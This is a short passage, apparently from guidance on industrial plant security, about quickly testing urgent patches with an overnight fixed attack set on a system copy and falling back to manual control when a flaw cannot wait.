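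The plant can prepare a short test in advance for urgent patches. For instance, it could run its fixed attack set overnight on a copy of the patched system, and the process engineer could compare the results with those of the last accepted version the next morning. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave overnight, the plant can patch at once and switch to manual control until the results are in. The yearly operator exercise should include that switch.
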